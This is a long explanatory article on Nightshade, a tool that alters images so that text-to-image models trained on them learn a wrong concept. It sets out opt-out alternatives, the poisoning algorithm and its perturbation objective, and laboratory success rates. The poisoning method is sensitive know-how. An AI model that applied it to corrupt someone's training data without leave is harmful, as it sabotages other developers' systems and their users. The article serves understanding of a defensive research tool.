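# Nightshade and the Poisoning of Text-to-Image Training Data as a Deterrent to Scraping

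## How text-to-image models are trained and why owners turned to poisoning

Nightshade is a program that alters digital images to damage the AI models that train on them. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago built it for artists, photographers and other owners of images that companies copy from the web without permission. A person who looks at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog, but a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written prompts, learns to associate the picture with something else. If enough such pictures enter the training data, the model may draw a cat whenever a prompt mentions a dog. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 altered images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version of a popular open model, drew for one prompt. It is harder to say whether a similar result holds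 for commercial models that train on billions of images, and whether the threat changes what companies do. Both depend on how these models learn.

### From a captioned photo to a trained model

Companies and research groups train text-to-image models on captioned images gathered in bulk from web pages, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog running in snow". The caption is usually ALT text, the description that a page's code attaches to an image in case the image fails to load. Shan and colleagues put the training sets of models like Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 at between 500 million and 5 billion images.

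Most of the models at issue use latent diffusion, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach et al., 2021) introduced to save computing. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training a powerful one often took hundreds of GPU days. Much of that computation went into fine detail that viewers hardly notice, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). To avoid this, latent diffusion first uses a network called the feature extractor to compress the photo x into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent z = E(x). Engineers train this network beforehand, together with a decoder that turns latents back into pictures. The part that learns to generate images works only on latents.

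A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into vectors. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion typically takes its text encoder from CLIP. CLIP has one half for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together until a picture and its caption produced similar vectors. The similarity works as a score for how well any image and text match, which has made CLIP useful well beyond Stable Diffusion. Two uses of this score matter for poisoning. People who assemble datasets use it to discard images with ill-fitting captions, and researchers use it to judge whether a generated picture shows what the prompt asked for.

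Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The software adds random noise ε to the dog's latent, a little or a lot depending on a step number t. It passes the noised latent zₜ to a third network, the denoiser, along with t and the encoded caption c. The denoiser has to predict the noise, and the software adjusts its weights to shrink the error

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the prediction. When the noise is light, the outline of the dog is still there and the caption adds little. When the noise is heavy, almost nothing of the photo remains, and the denoiser can do well only if its weights already encode what the latents of pictures captioned "dog" tend to look like. This is how the word gets tied to an appearance.

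The caption enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query vector from the image features at each position in the grid, and a key vector and a value vector from each word of the caption. For each position, it compares the query with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the match, written softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the vectors. Stable Diffusion does this on grids from 64 positions across down to 8. With the snow photo, positions on the dog's body should come to weight "dog" heavily, and the positions around it should come to weight "snow". *A-STAR* (2023) shows this pattern in a picture of a cat and a bird, where the attention for each word falls on the matching animal.

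To generate a picture, the model starts from a latent of pure noise, predicts and removes noise step by step, guided by the prompt, and passes the result to the decoder.

The denoiser trains only on the extractor's output, not on the photograph's pixels. This matters for poisoning because if the output for a photograph captioned "dog" resembles the latent of a cat, the model learns to associate the word "dog" slightly more with cats, whatever a person would see in the picture.

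### Training from scratch and continued training

A company that trains a model from scratch starts the denoiser with random weights and trains it on the entire dataset. Shan and colleagues cite 150,000 GPU hours, or about $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion. In continued training, the company trains a finished model on additional images, which costs far less. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each trained this way from an earlier version, as was XL 1.0 from XL 0.9. Other firms, including NovelAI and Scenario.gg, continued training public models on images suited to their own products.

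Companies keep training their models on freshly scraped data because more and better images improve the output, and because a model's training data contains nothing that appeared after its last scrape. These regular updates also create openings for poisoning, since an image posted today cannot affect a finished model unless a later update includes it. But a model in continued training already firmly associates "dog" with dogs, and the poison has to override that association. Shan and colleagues therefore tested both continued training and training from scratch.

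### Data poisoning and the old arithmetic

Data poisoning means placing altered examples in training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. In the Nightshade setting, the poisoner has no access to the company's training process. They can only experiment on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, then put images and captions online where a scraper will find them.

The crude method is dirty-label poisoning, which pairs images with captions that visibly don't match them. The poisoner picks a concept to corrupt, such as "dog", and an unrelated destination concept, such as "cat". They collect captions that contain the word "dog" and don't mention cats, then pair them with pictures of cats that contain no dogs. For example, a photo of a cat might get the caption "a dog running in snow". An ordinary visitor to the web page would probably not notice, since browsers show ALT text only when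 the image fails to load. But anyone who inspects the dataset would notice at once, and a CLIP score is likely to expose the mismatch too.

Nightshade produces clean-label poison, which avoids this. A photo of a dog has a caption describing a dog, so the pair looks correct to a human reviewer, but small changes to the pixels shift the extractor's output towards that of a cat. In older work on image classifiers, "clean-label" meant only that the attacker did not control the labels.

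Until 2023 few people thought that either approach could work on a large image generator. Their doubts came from research on classifiers, models that sort images into categories. A backdoor attack trains a classifier to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears, such as a particular patch of pixels. In the studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed, this required poisoning more than 5% of the training set. Indiscriminate attacks, which try to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy, required 20%, and one backdoor attack on a diffusion model required half of the dataset. For LAION-Aesthetic, an open collection of 600 million captioned images, 5% is 30 million pictures and 20% is 120 million, more than any group of artists could produce.

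The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the poisoned images have to compete with the whole dataset. Shan and colleagues argued that they compete mainly with clean images of the poisoned concept and closely related concepts. They counted the word "dog" in only about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic. That is still about 600,000 images, so poisoning is conceivable but not easy.

### What owners can do without poisoning

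The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner asks crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit certain addresses. Compliance is voluntary. Site owners first used the file to reduce the load on their servers. They can also name individual crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and ask them to stay off the whole site.

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied how well robots.txt serves visual artists. Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao worked on both this paper and Nightshade. Of the 203 professional artists surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once they knew what it was, many wanted to use it, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it. The researchers' tests only partly supported that distrust. On their test websites, ByteDance's crawler ignored the file, but those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that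 publishes a downloadable archive of the web, obeyed it. Many other crawlers never visited the test sites, so their behavior remains unknown.

The alternatives also have gaps. The art platform DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag for web pages, but when Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2024, they found it on only 17. Owners can also add works to opt-out lists, which help only if the developer consults them. Services such as Cloudflare block crawlers at the network level. This is the only measure here that does not depend on the crawler's cooperation, but the block lists were incomplete and could not stop AI training by Google or Meta.

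Robots.txt also applies to a whole website, not to individual pictures. An artist who shows work on someone else's platform may have no say over its robots.txt file, and a copy that a fan reposts elsewhere falls under that site's rules. A notice inside the image file would in principle travel with the picture, but such metadata is easy to alter and often gets lost, as de Champris (2026) points out in *Copyright & AI*. De Champris was writing for a technology-industry site that opposes making these notices mandatory, but the technical point seems sound.

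In the European Union, an owner's objection has legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For works online, a machine-readable notice is enough. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), companies that sign the voluntary code of practice under the Act also promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt.

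The law lacks an agreed form for the opt-out notice. The Commission has been trying to draw up a list of accepted protocols, but according to de Champris, the first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement and the Commission postponed the second. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) wrote on 1 October that creators still had no reliable way to communicate an opt-out to the companies it binds.

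On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. The proposal would let a site owner use one robots.txt entry, headed `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`, to refuse AI training by every participating company. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would support it. It has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks adoption by companies of this size could make it a standard in practice.

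The new scheme makes opting out simpler for owners, who until now had to keep up with a growing list of crawler names. Its reach is less clear for images, because neither Midjourney nor Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was among the four companies backing it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that, as of 10 November, Anthropic had begun to roll out support, OpenAI promised it within months, Google planned it for 2027 and Meta had made no commitment. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, objected that the four had not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) notes that a general robots.txt rule addressed to all crawlers does not count as a refusal under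 the scheme, so owners who relied on one will have to opt out again.

### Why compliance is hard to check

A site owner can see in the server's logs which crawlers came and what they took, but not what happened to the files afterwards. For example, owners can opt out of Google's training by listing Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler goes by that name. Google can still fetch the page for its search engine, and the owner has to trust that the copy stays out of the training data.

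Abu-Fadel cites the analytics firm ScalePost's finding that only 0.15% of the roughly one billion requests the four companies' crawlers made to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days were for robots.txt. This small share doesn't necessarily mean that the crawlers neglected the file. It comes to about 1.5 million requests, or up to a thousand a day for each property, and a crawler that has fetched the file once can apply it to thousands of pages.

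Disclosure rules help large publishers more than individuals. Under the AI Act, providers must publish summaries of their training data, which should list the top 10% of scraped domains, or fewer for small providers. An illustrator's portfolio site is unlikely to appear there, and the European Commission only recommends that providers answer questions about particular domains. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google, faced a similar problem with text. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice on 3 November to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, in part because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles.

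Poisoning appeals to owners because it requires neither the trainer's cooperation nor proof of what the trainer did. Shan and colleagues present it as a defense against scrapers that ignore opt-outs, reasoning that the risk of a damaged model would discourage unauthorized training.

The same laboratory had already released Glaze, which alters an artist's pictures to make the artist's style harder to imitate. Glaze is aimed at people who fine-tune a model, which means training their own copy of it a little further, on ten or twenty of those pictures. Nightshade is meant to corrupt the base model itself, so that everyone who uses it gets the wrong picture for the poisoned concept.

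## How a Nightshade image is made

### Few samples and no visible mismatch

Shan and colleagues wanted Nightshade to work with few images, because the poisoner doesn't know which sites a company will scrape, or when, and most of the images they post may never enter a training set. They also wanted each image to match its caption well enough to pass both a human check and an automatic filter.

Shawn Shan described dirty-label poison as trivial in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023). Its captions visibly don't fit the images, though, and it takes a lot of images to work. When the Chicago group tried it on Stable Diffusion XL, 500 mismatched pairs had no obvious effect on the model's pictures of dogs, and the damage became clear only at 1,000.

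Nightshade deals with the two problems separately. It carefully chooses captions and destination images so that each pair has more effect on training. It then hides the mismatch between image and caption with a small change to the pixels, called a perturbation.

### Why ordinary training images partly cancel out

In training, different photos of dogs change the model's weights in different directions. One might show a black dog asleep on a sofa, another a white dog in the snow, and a third, captioned "best friends at the lake", might barely show the dog at all. The changes related to dogs are common to many photos and add up, while the rest vary in direction and largely cancel out. Shan and colleagues call this cancellation destructive interference and attribute it to the variety of captions, compositions and visual features in natural images.

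As an idealized example, suppose each training image nudges the model's weights by a distance of 1. If 100 nudges all point the same way, they move the weights by 100. If they point in random directions, they move the weights by only about √100 = 10, and it would take about 10,000 random nudges to match the 100 consistent ones. Nudges from real photos of dogs fall somewhere in between, since the photos all show dogs, and real nudges also change as training goes on. Still, a small set of very consistent examples could outweigh a much larger set of ordinary ones.

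Shan and colleagues make their poison consistent in three ways. They use captions that are mainly about the poisoned concept, so that the poison affects the word "dog" rather than "sofa" or "snow". They use a single destination concept, such as "cat", for all the images. They also generate the pictures of that concept with a text-to-image model, which produces the model's typical depiction of a cat rather than, say, a cat half hidden by a curtain.

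At this point the poison is still dirty-label, with generated cats under captions about dogs. To make the images match their captions, Shan and colleagues replace each cat with a real photo of a dog, altered so that the feature extractor's output for it resembles the output for the cat. They call the generated cats anchor images because each is a fixed target for the alteration. Earlier researchers had used the same technique to make clean-label poison for classifiers.

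The choice of anchor seems to matter a good deal. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the group also got poor results when it tried to adapt Glaze, its earlier tool against style imitation. Glaze pushes each artwork towards a restyled version of itself, so its targets vary as much as the artworks do. This variety may explain the poor results, since Nightshade depends heavily on consistency.

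### The algorithm

The poisoner chooses a concept C to poison and an unrelated destination concept A. They also need a large collection of captioned images of C and an open text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. The algorithm has three steps.

**Choosing the captions.** The open model's text encoder, written M here, turns each caption t into a vector and does the same for the concept word. The software then computes their cosine similarity,

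M(t)·M(C) / (‖M(t)‖ ‖M(C)‖)

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. "A photo of a dog" should score high for the concept "dog", and "a family picnic by the lake with the dog" should score lower. The software keeps the 5,000 captions with the highest scores and draws as many as it needs from them at random. Because of the random draw, a defender who reruns the algorithm won't get the same set. It is not entirely clear how selective this step was in practice, because in describing their experiments Shan and colleagues mention 5,000 natural samples drawn at random, without the ranking.

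The poisoner generates the anchors by prompting the open model with "a photo of cat" once for each caption. If the destination is a style rather than an object, the prompt asks for a painting in that style. The anchors differ a little because each starts from different random noise, but all are typical examples of the concept.

**Altering the photos.** Each chosen caption came with a natural image x, in this case a real photo of a dog. The software pairs x with an anchor xᵃ and looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

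‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

Here δ is a set of small changes, one for each color value of each pixel, and x + δ is the altered photo. F is the feature extractor of the open model. The first term is the squared distance between the extractor's outputs for the altered dog photo and the cat image, and it shrinks as those outputs become more alike.

The second term keeps the alteration hard to see. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, measures how different two images look. It runs both through a neural network trained to recognize objects and compares the network's internal responses, with weights fitted to people's judgments of similarity. Two identical images score 0. The perturbation budget p, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07, is the largest difference the poisoner will accept. As long as the score stays below p, the second term is zero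 and the software can change the photo without penalty. Above p, any further increase in the score adds a penalty, and α sets how heavily that penalty counts against a better match with the cat.

People notice a faint ripple in a clear sky much more easily than the same ripple in fur. LPIPS partly accounts for this difference, so the software can make its larger changes where they are hard to spot. A simpler rule that limited how much any single pixel can change would treat the sky and the fur alike.

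The search starts from the original photo. At each step the software computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels at once to lower it. Shan and colleagues used Adam, a standard method for this kind of search, for 500 steps. Each image took an average of 94 seconds on a Titan RTX, a graphics card from 2018. At that rate, 100 images would take a little over two and a half hours.

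The altered photo keeps its original caption, which was accurate to begin with, and the poisoner posts the two together.

The poisoner can tune the photo only against the open model's extractor. If the company uses a different extractor, the method depends on that extractor responding to the photo in much the same way, which researchers call transfer.

### One image, from dog to cat

Suppose the starting image is a photo of a brown dog on a lawn with the caption "a photo of a dog". The software selects the pair because the caption ranks near the top for similarity to the concept "dog". The open model then generates an anchor image, perhaps a tabby cat facing the camera, and the software searches for small changes to the dog photo that bring its features closer to the anchor's.

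A person looking at the finished image sees a brown dog on a lawn. If they compare it with the original, they might notice faint new texture, most likely in smooth areas such as an out-of-focus background.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, studied what the released Nightshade program adds to a picture at its default settings. The changes followed the content of each picture and were far from random noise. Their energy was concentrated along the same directions as the picture's dominant lines and textures. This fits the algorithm's search, which has to alter the features of one particular photo inconspicuously. It also gives a detector regular patterns to learn, which Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) exploited in *LightShed*.

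The feature extractor's output changes far more than the picture seems to. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the extractor turns a photo 512 pixels wide and high, which holds 786,432 color values, into a grid of 16,384 numbers. Each of those numbers depends on many pixels. If the software changes all of those pixels slightly, each in the direction that moves the output as intended, the effects add up to a large shift, though no single change is conspicuous. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Micah Goldblum, who has built similar tools, compared such changes to optical illusions.

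After 500 steps, the output for the dog photo is much closer to the output for the tabby than at the start. The match may be incomplete, because the budget limits how much the photo can change and some photos' outputs will be harder to shift than others.

The search is designed to change only the output of Stable Diffusion's extractor. An altered dog can therefore move towards a cat in that output and still stay close to the original dog in another network. This may be why altered images still grouped with their originals by content in the tests by Martin and colleagues, which measured the grouping inside LightShed, a network built to detect perturbations. A CLIP score might miss the problem for the same reason, since CLIP is also a different network and may still match the photo to its dog caption.

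If a company scrapes the pair and trains a model on it, the denoiser receives the caption "a photo of a dog" with a latent that resembles a cat's. This shifts the model's association with the word "dog" slightly towards cats. One pair makes almost no difference, but a hundred pairs, all shifted towards similar cats, repeatedly push the same weights in the same direction.

If the poison succeeds, a user who later asks for a dog gets a clear picture of a cat, not a dog with an odd texture. This is probably because the model has already learned to generate cats from many ordinary photos, so the poison only has to make the word "dog" produce them.

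Shan and colleagues used cross-attention maps, which show which parts of a generated picture a given word influences most, to look for this change inside the model. They poisoned "hat" with "banana" as the destination, and "handbag" with "fork". The map for "hat" highlighted a hat in the clean model and a banana in the poisoned one, where the map for "handbag" highlighted a fork.

The maps help rule out the possibility that the poisoned model simply ignores the word "hat" and draws a banana for some unrelated reason. The word still strongly influences the picture, but it now produces the wrong object. The maps are only two examples, presumably ones where the poison worked well, so they are better evidence of how Nightshade succeeds than of how often it does.

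### From the paper to the released app

The Chicago group has released two versions of Nightshade. One is an app for artists, and the other is research code for people who want to study the attack.

In the paper, the poisoner picks both the poisoned concept and the destination. In the app, according to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the software analyzes each picture and suggests a one-word tag for its main subject, which the owner should check and correct. A photo of a girl in a forest should be tagged "girl", but a picture of Supergirl should be tagged "supergirl". The app selects the destination automatically, without the owner's input, according to the developers' notes to *nightshade-release*, the University of Chicago's research code.

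The owner supplies the picture, so the app needs no collection of captions. The altered picture has little effect unless a model trains on it together with the right word, or tag. The developers therefore ask owners to put the tag in the alt text, in the caption or at least somewhere near the image. They advise against labeling a picture as "Nightshaded" because a company could then easily filter it out.

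Owners can also adjust the strength of the perturbation with the "intensity" setting. A higher intensity makes the poison stronger but usually makes the changes more visible. The "render quality" setting controls how long the program searches for the best result. On a computer without a suitable graphics card, a job that should take 20 minutes can take five hours if other programs are using up the memory. In the University of Chicago guide, the developers say that owners who care most about how the picture looks can choose a lower intensity than the default. They lose little by doing so, because the poison is meant to damage a model, not to protect that particular picture.

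Artists care about visible changes. In a survey that Shan conducted for Glaze, artists became less willing to post altered versions of their work as the perturbation budget rose from 0.03 to 0.2. Martin and colleagues, summarizing earlier attempts to remove such perturbations, note that they are easier to separate from the art in flat-shaded pictures than in rough or heavily textured ones, which hide them fairly well. The perturbations are probably also easier to see in flat-colored illustrations.

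On the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page, the developers recommend that artists whose style others might copy run Nightshade first and then Glaze, rather than post images treated with Nightshade alone. Using both may leave more visible flaws. The developers also warn that the two programs interfere with each other somewhat. They were working on a combined tool and planned to release it.

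The Nightshade app has changed little since its release. Version 1.0 for Windows came out on 18 January 2024, and version 1.0.2 for Mac, which fixed a bug, followed on 2 April. In September 2026 the University of Chicago home page for Nightshade and Glaze announced Glaze 2.2, with support for newer graphics cards, but no new version of Nightshade.

Nightshade's research code starts from a pool of more than 500 captioned images, selects 100 of them and lets the researcher choose the destination. It limits how much each pixel can change, whereas the app and the paper use LPIPS. According to the developers, the pixel limit gives more stable results but more visible perturbations. Outside tests that use this code are therefore not testing quite the same images that artists post.

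The developers also advise against testing Nightshade with DreamBooth or LoRA, two popular ways of fine-tuning a model on a few images, because Nightshade targets full-scale training. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a model on a few altered images and nothing goes wrong, that is weak evidence against the paper's claim.

### What an ordinary user cannot do

Shan and colleagues assume that the poisoner can add a small number of captioned images to the training set and can freely change both the pictures and the captions. They say a typical internet user could do this. That seems right for posting one altered picture with a caption, but much less so for producing the full set of poisoned images they tested.

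The poisoner in the paper picks suitable images from thousands of captioned images of one concept, while an illustrator starts with their own portfolio, which might contain 30 pictures of 20 different subjects. Many will show several things at once, such as a knight, a dragon and a castle, but the app can poison only one concept per picture. The picture may also have a poetic title that names none of them. Illustrators can add the concept's tag as alt text on their own sites, but some platforms don't allow this, and a fan who reposts the picture elsewhere decides what the caption says.

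A single artist is therefore unlikely to supply enough poison for a common concept. Many artists would have to poison the same concept and agree on which other concept their images should imitate. If one artist's dogs resemble cats to the feature extractor and another's resemble toasters, their effects partly cancel, as the effects of ordinary photos do. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners could coordinate on the terms they share. Disney, for example, might poison "Cinderella" on its own but work with other owners on "mermaid".

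The app does some of this coordination automatically. The developers explain in the guide that the attack is strongest if every picture of a concept shifts in the same direction, for example if all cars come to resemble cows. Since the app chooses which concept the pictures shift toward, strangers who enter the same tag can contribute to the same attack without contacting each other. But three owners with similar photos might type "dog", "puppy" and "husky", and the guide doesn't specify whether the app would then choose the same target concept for all three.

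The advice to use specific tags also involves a trade-off. Fewer clean images are tagged "supergirl" than "girl", so each poisoned picture of Supergirl should have more effect on the model. But fewer people have pictures of Supergirl to poison.

An ordinary user also has less control over what happens to a picture after Nightshade alters it. The developers ask owners to resize or watermark a picture before running the program, so that the poison keeps its full effect. But a social media platform may resize and compress the picture again when the owner uploads it, and a scraper that collects it there gets the platform's version.

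## Laboratory tests of poisoning one concept

In its laboratory tests, the Chicago group put poisoned images directly into a training set, without scraping them from artists' websites, then trained a model on the set and checked what the model drew. The results show what a given number of poisoned images can do once a model trains on them. Owners would have to post more than that number, perhaps many more, since not every image they post will reach a training set intact.

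### How rare each concept is

Nightshade depends on concept sparsity, meaning that any one concept appears in only a small fraction of a large training set. The group measured this in LAION-Aesthetic by treating each noun in its 600 million captions as a concept and counting the captions that contain it. Shan reports that more than 92% of the concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000.

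Counting only the captions that contain a given word understates how many clean images compete with the poisoned ones, because a photo captioned "puppy" also teaches a model something about dogs. The group therefore also calculated semantic frequency, which adds the captions of related concepts. They ran each word through CLIP's text encoder and treated two words as related if the distance between their vectors was below 4.8, a cutoff based on the distances between known synonyms. By this count, more than 92% of concepts are each linked to less than 0.2% of the images (1.2 million).

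| Concept | Captions containing the word | Captions containing it or a related concept |
|---|---|---|
| dragon | 0.049% (about 294,000) | 0.104% (about 624,000) |
| fantasy | 0.040% (about 240,000) | 0.047% (about 282,000) |
| portrait | 0.17% (about 1 million) | 3.28% (about 20 million) |

"Portrait" is about four times as common as "fantasy" by word frequency, but about 70 times as common by semantic frequency, which includes related concepts. When the group tried dirty-label poison on 15 objects, the less common ones were easier to corrupt, and semantic frequency predicted the difficulty better than word frequency did. "Portrait" is therefore probably much harder to poison than one would expect from its word frequency.

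The 92% figure also makes the typical target look rarer than it is, because it counts every noun equally, including those that hardly anyone types into an image generator. The group looked at ten words common in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. These appeared in 0.07% of captions on average, or about 420,000, and four of the ten were above the 0.04% line. The introduction to the Nightshade chapter in Shan puts the number of training images for a concept "on the order of thousands", but hundreds of thousands is closer for words that people use in prompts. That is still a tiny part of 600 million, so the basic point holds, but the poisoner has more images to overcome than the introduction implies.

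### How the group ran the tests

For training from scratch, the group built a latent diffusion model, LD-CC, on 1 million captioned images from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of about 3.3 million. Training each model took eight days on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. Using the smaller dataset reduced image quality only slightly. The model's FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 17.5, compared with 16.8 for a version trained on the full dataset.

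For continued training, the group updated each of three finished models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) on newly sampled images from LAION-5B, the larger collection that contains LAION-Aesthetic. Shan gives the size of the update as 100,000 captioned images, but an appendix to the original paper gives 50,000. The same 100 poisoned images would make up twice as large a share of the smaller update.

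The group attacked 121 concepts, of which 91 were everyday objects such as "dog" and "boat" and 30 were art styles, from impressionism to anime. For each one they picked a random destination concept from the same category for it to turn into. The photos they altered came from a part of LAION-5B that the finished models were unlikely to have trained on. In the main tests the poisoner had the clean version of the model under attack, which is the easiest case for a poisoner.

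After training, the group prompted the model with "a photo of" the object, or "a painting in" the style, and generated 1,000 images. A CLIP classifier assigned each image to one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. The attack success rate is the share of images that got the wrong label. Images from clean models also get the wrong label in less than 8% of cases, so a rate of about 5% means the poisoning had no effect.

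The group also recruited 185 people through the survey platform Prolific. Each rated 20 images on a five-point scale for how well the prompt described them, and the two lowest ratings counted as successful poisoning. This gave 3,700 ratings, or about 30 per concept before dividing them among four models and several amounts of poison. The human results are therefore useful as averages, but there are too few ratings to learn much about any particular concept.

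Neither measure requires the model to draw the destination concept. If a prompt for a dog produces a cat or an unrecognizable image, the attack counts as a success. This is reasonable for a tool meant to deter scraping, since the scraping company's customers don't get a dog in either case. But a high success rate alone doesn't show that the poisoner controls what appears. The group's example pictures are better evidence of that, and with 100 or more poisoned images they mostly show the destination concept.

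### How many poisoned images it took

The group first tested dirty-label poison, the plain mismatched pairs, as a baseline for Nightshade. On the model trained from scratch, 500 pairs gave a success rate of 77% as measured by CLIP and 82% as judged by the human raters, and 1,000 pairs gave 92% and 98%. The three finished models needed slightly more pairs. Their success rate was about 85% by both measures with 750 pairs and above 90% with 1,000.

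People generally judged the attacks more successful than CLIP did. One likely reason is that CLIP has to choose a label from a fixed list. It may still label a picture of a badly deformed dog "dog" because none of the other 90 objects is a closer match, while a person can say that the picture is wrong.

Styles were easier to corrupt than objects. Shan suggests this is because a style covers the whole picture, while an object takes up only part of it. If so, the method may work better for illustrators who want to poison a style than for photographers who want to poison a common object.

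With 50 Nightshade images, the success rate was 70 to 80%, and with 200 it was above 84% on all four models. The researchers describe about 100 images as enough for a successful attack, less than a fifth of what dirty-label poison requires. Their adaptation of Glaze for the same purpose needed about 800.

Nightshade's success rate against Stable Diffusion XL was 85% with 100 poisoned images, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300, so most of the effect comes from the first hundred. In two other tests of the same model with 200 poisoned images, however, the rate was 91%, perhaps because the researchers averaged over different concepts.

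The original paper's abstract states the result more strongly, saying that Nightshade can "completely control" the output of a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL with "less than 100" samples. That is an exaggeration by the classifier's count, since it still classified about 15% of images as the right concept at 100 samples, and 20% to 30% at 50 samples.

However, many of the pictures that passed were poor. When the group asked its raters whether the nominally correct images were usable, they accepted only 40% at 25 poisoned samples and 20% at 50. One such rejected image showed a dog with six legs. If 20 to 30% of pictures pass at 50 samples and a fifth of those are usable, only about 5% of all the pictures are both correct and usable. By that measure the abstract is not far off, although "control" still seems the wrong word for an attack that sometimes produces a deformed dog instead of a cat.

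Shan doesn't report, alongside the usability figures, how many of a clean model's pictures the same raters would have accepted. That comparison matters because image generators of 2023 often drew extra fingers and limbs even without poisoning. The fall from 40% to 20% as the amount of poison doubled is good evidence that poison harms picture quality, but it is harder to say how much of the rejection at 25 samples was due to poison.

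### Poisoned images against clean ones

The number of poisoned images needed depends on how many clean images of the same concept are in the training data. To measure this, the group added clean images from LAION-5B to the data of the model trained from scratch. They varied the number of clean images related to the poisoned concept from 5,000 to 100,000, and looked for the amount of poison that pushed the success rate above 90%. The results lay close to a straight line,

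y = 0.02x

where x is the number of related clean images and y is the number of poisoned images needed. With 5,000 related clean images it takes about 100 poisoned ones, and with 100,000 it takes about 2,000.

This relation is probably the most useful result in the study. It supports the group's theory that poison competes with images of the same and similar concepts, not with the whole dataset. It also means that the number of poison images needed to corrupt a concept depends on how many clean images they compete with, so a figure such as "100 images" needs to be reported with that number.

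The line is an average from one small model and may not hold outside the range the group tested. It already seems a little low at the bottom end. Before the group added anything, the training data held an average of 2,260 related images per concept. Two percent of that is 45, but 50 poisoned images gave success rates of only 70 to 80%. The test stopped at 100,000 related images, while LAION-Aesthetic has more than 600,000 for "dragon" alone. These experiments can't show whether the line continues that far in web-scale training.

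The three finished models do not appear to follow the rule. During their original training, they had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images. Two percent of that would be nearly 20,000, but about 100 poisoned images were enough.

The most likely explanation is that the original training images set the model's starting weights, but only the new images change those weights during the update. If 986,000 of roughly 600 million images relate to a typical concept, a random update of 100,000 images would contain about 160 related to it. A hundred poisoned images would then make up more than a third of the images the model learns the concept from during the update, or more than half in an update of 50,000.

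This makes the result for continued training less surprising, and it also shows that much depends on the size of the update. A model's earlier training does seem to provide some resistance, since poison equal to 2% of the related clean images was enough when training from scratch, while the proportion in continued training was closer to 60%. But the main tests used only one size of update. A company that trained on 10 million new images would include about 16,000 related to the typical concept, and nobody has tested whether 100 poisoned images would still have an effect at that scale.

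The group also tested whether the damage fades once the poisoning stops. They took a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 that had trained on 500 poisoned images and trained it further on 200,000 clean images from LAION-5B. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time. By comparison, it succeeded 87% of the time on the same model immediately after training on 200 poisoned images, so the clean data probably repaired only a little of the damage.

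This result is encouraging for owners, who might not have to keep posting poisoned images forever. But the test was fairly easy. The model began with 500 poisoned images, five times the number in the headline result. By the same estimate as before, 200,000 random images would include only about 330 related to the concept, so clean examples of it never outnumbered the poisoned ones. A harder test would start with 100 poisoned images and follow them with a much larger update, or with clean images the company had picked specifically to repair the concept.

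### Other models and longer prompts

A poisoner rarely has the model that a company is training. To see how much this matters, the group made poison with each of their four models and tested it on all four, using 200 poisoned images each time. The success rate was between 87% and 96% when the poison was used against the model it was made with, and between 72% and 90% when it was used against a different one.

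| Model used to make the poison | Success against LD-CC | Success against Stable Diffusion 2 | Success against Stable Diffusion XL | Success against DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

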